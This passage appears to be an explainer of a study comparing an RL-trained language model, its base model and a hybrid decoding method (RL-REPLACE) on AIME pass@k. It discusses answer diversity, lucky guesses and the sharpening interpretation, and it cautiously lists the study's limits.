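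The order is the same for Qwen3-8B at 256 attempts, with leads of 5.7 points over the RL model and 4.2 points over the base model. This repeats the result with another model, but on the same 120 problems.

To test whether mixing complete answers from both models would work as well as RL-REPLACE, Zhang and colleagues used the RL model for each attempt with probability 0.92 and the base model otherwise. This gave almost the same pass@1 as RL-REPLACE (19.00% against 18.98%), but the mixture reached only 61.45% at 256 attempts, 6.05 points below RL-REPLACE (interval 0.93 to 10.98). With these weights, only about 20 of the 256 attempts come from the base model, so the mixture can add little of the base model's coverage. A larger share of base-model attempts would probably add more coverage but lower pass@1.

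RL-REPLACE also kept more variety than the RL model. Among 16 answers to a problem, the base model wrote 15.6 different openings on average, the RL model 3.2 and RL-REPLACE 9.7. The average numbers of different final answers were 9.42, 7.98 and 8.82, in the same order. The RL model's pass@256 was higher at a temperature of 0.6 than at 0.4 or 0.8, so changing the temperature didn't improve its coverage.

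Varied answers can also include lucky guesses. AIME answers are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Luck could explain some of the lead over the RL model, which gives fewer different answers, but is less likely to explain the lead over the base model, which gives more. Reading the reasoning behind the rare correct answers, as Yue and colleagues did, would show how many were lucky guesses.

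Zhang and colleagues conclude from these results that the RL model's own pass@k at large $k$ doesn't fully measure the value of its token choices. They don't claim that the results prove a new ability. RL-REPLACE is a hybrid of two models, so its successes can't be attributed to the RL model alone, and a limited number of attempts can't reveal everything a model can write. They also don't claim that the loss of variety causes the RL model's lower coverage.

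Even if the lead over the base model were certain, it would be compatible with sharpening. If a base model solves a problem in 0.1% of attempts, it has a 23% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. Raising the success rate to 1% increases that chance to 92% without making any new solution possible. Talwar and colleagues saw this kind of effect when they fine-tuned the instruction-trained Qwen2.5-7B towards its own power distribution. Training with a mild exponent of 1.5 raised pass@k at large $k$ above the starting model's, although the training used no correct answers.

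The comparison is also by number of attempts rather than compute, and each RL-REPLACE attempt takes more compute because it runs both models for every token. The most informative next step would be to draw many more base-model answers, perhaps ten thousand per problem, on the problems that only RL-REPLACE solved. A valid solution among them would show that the base model could already solve that problem.
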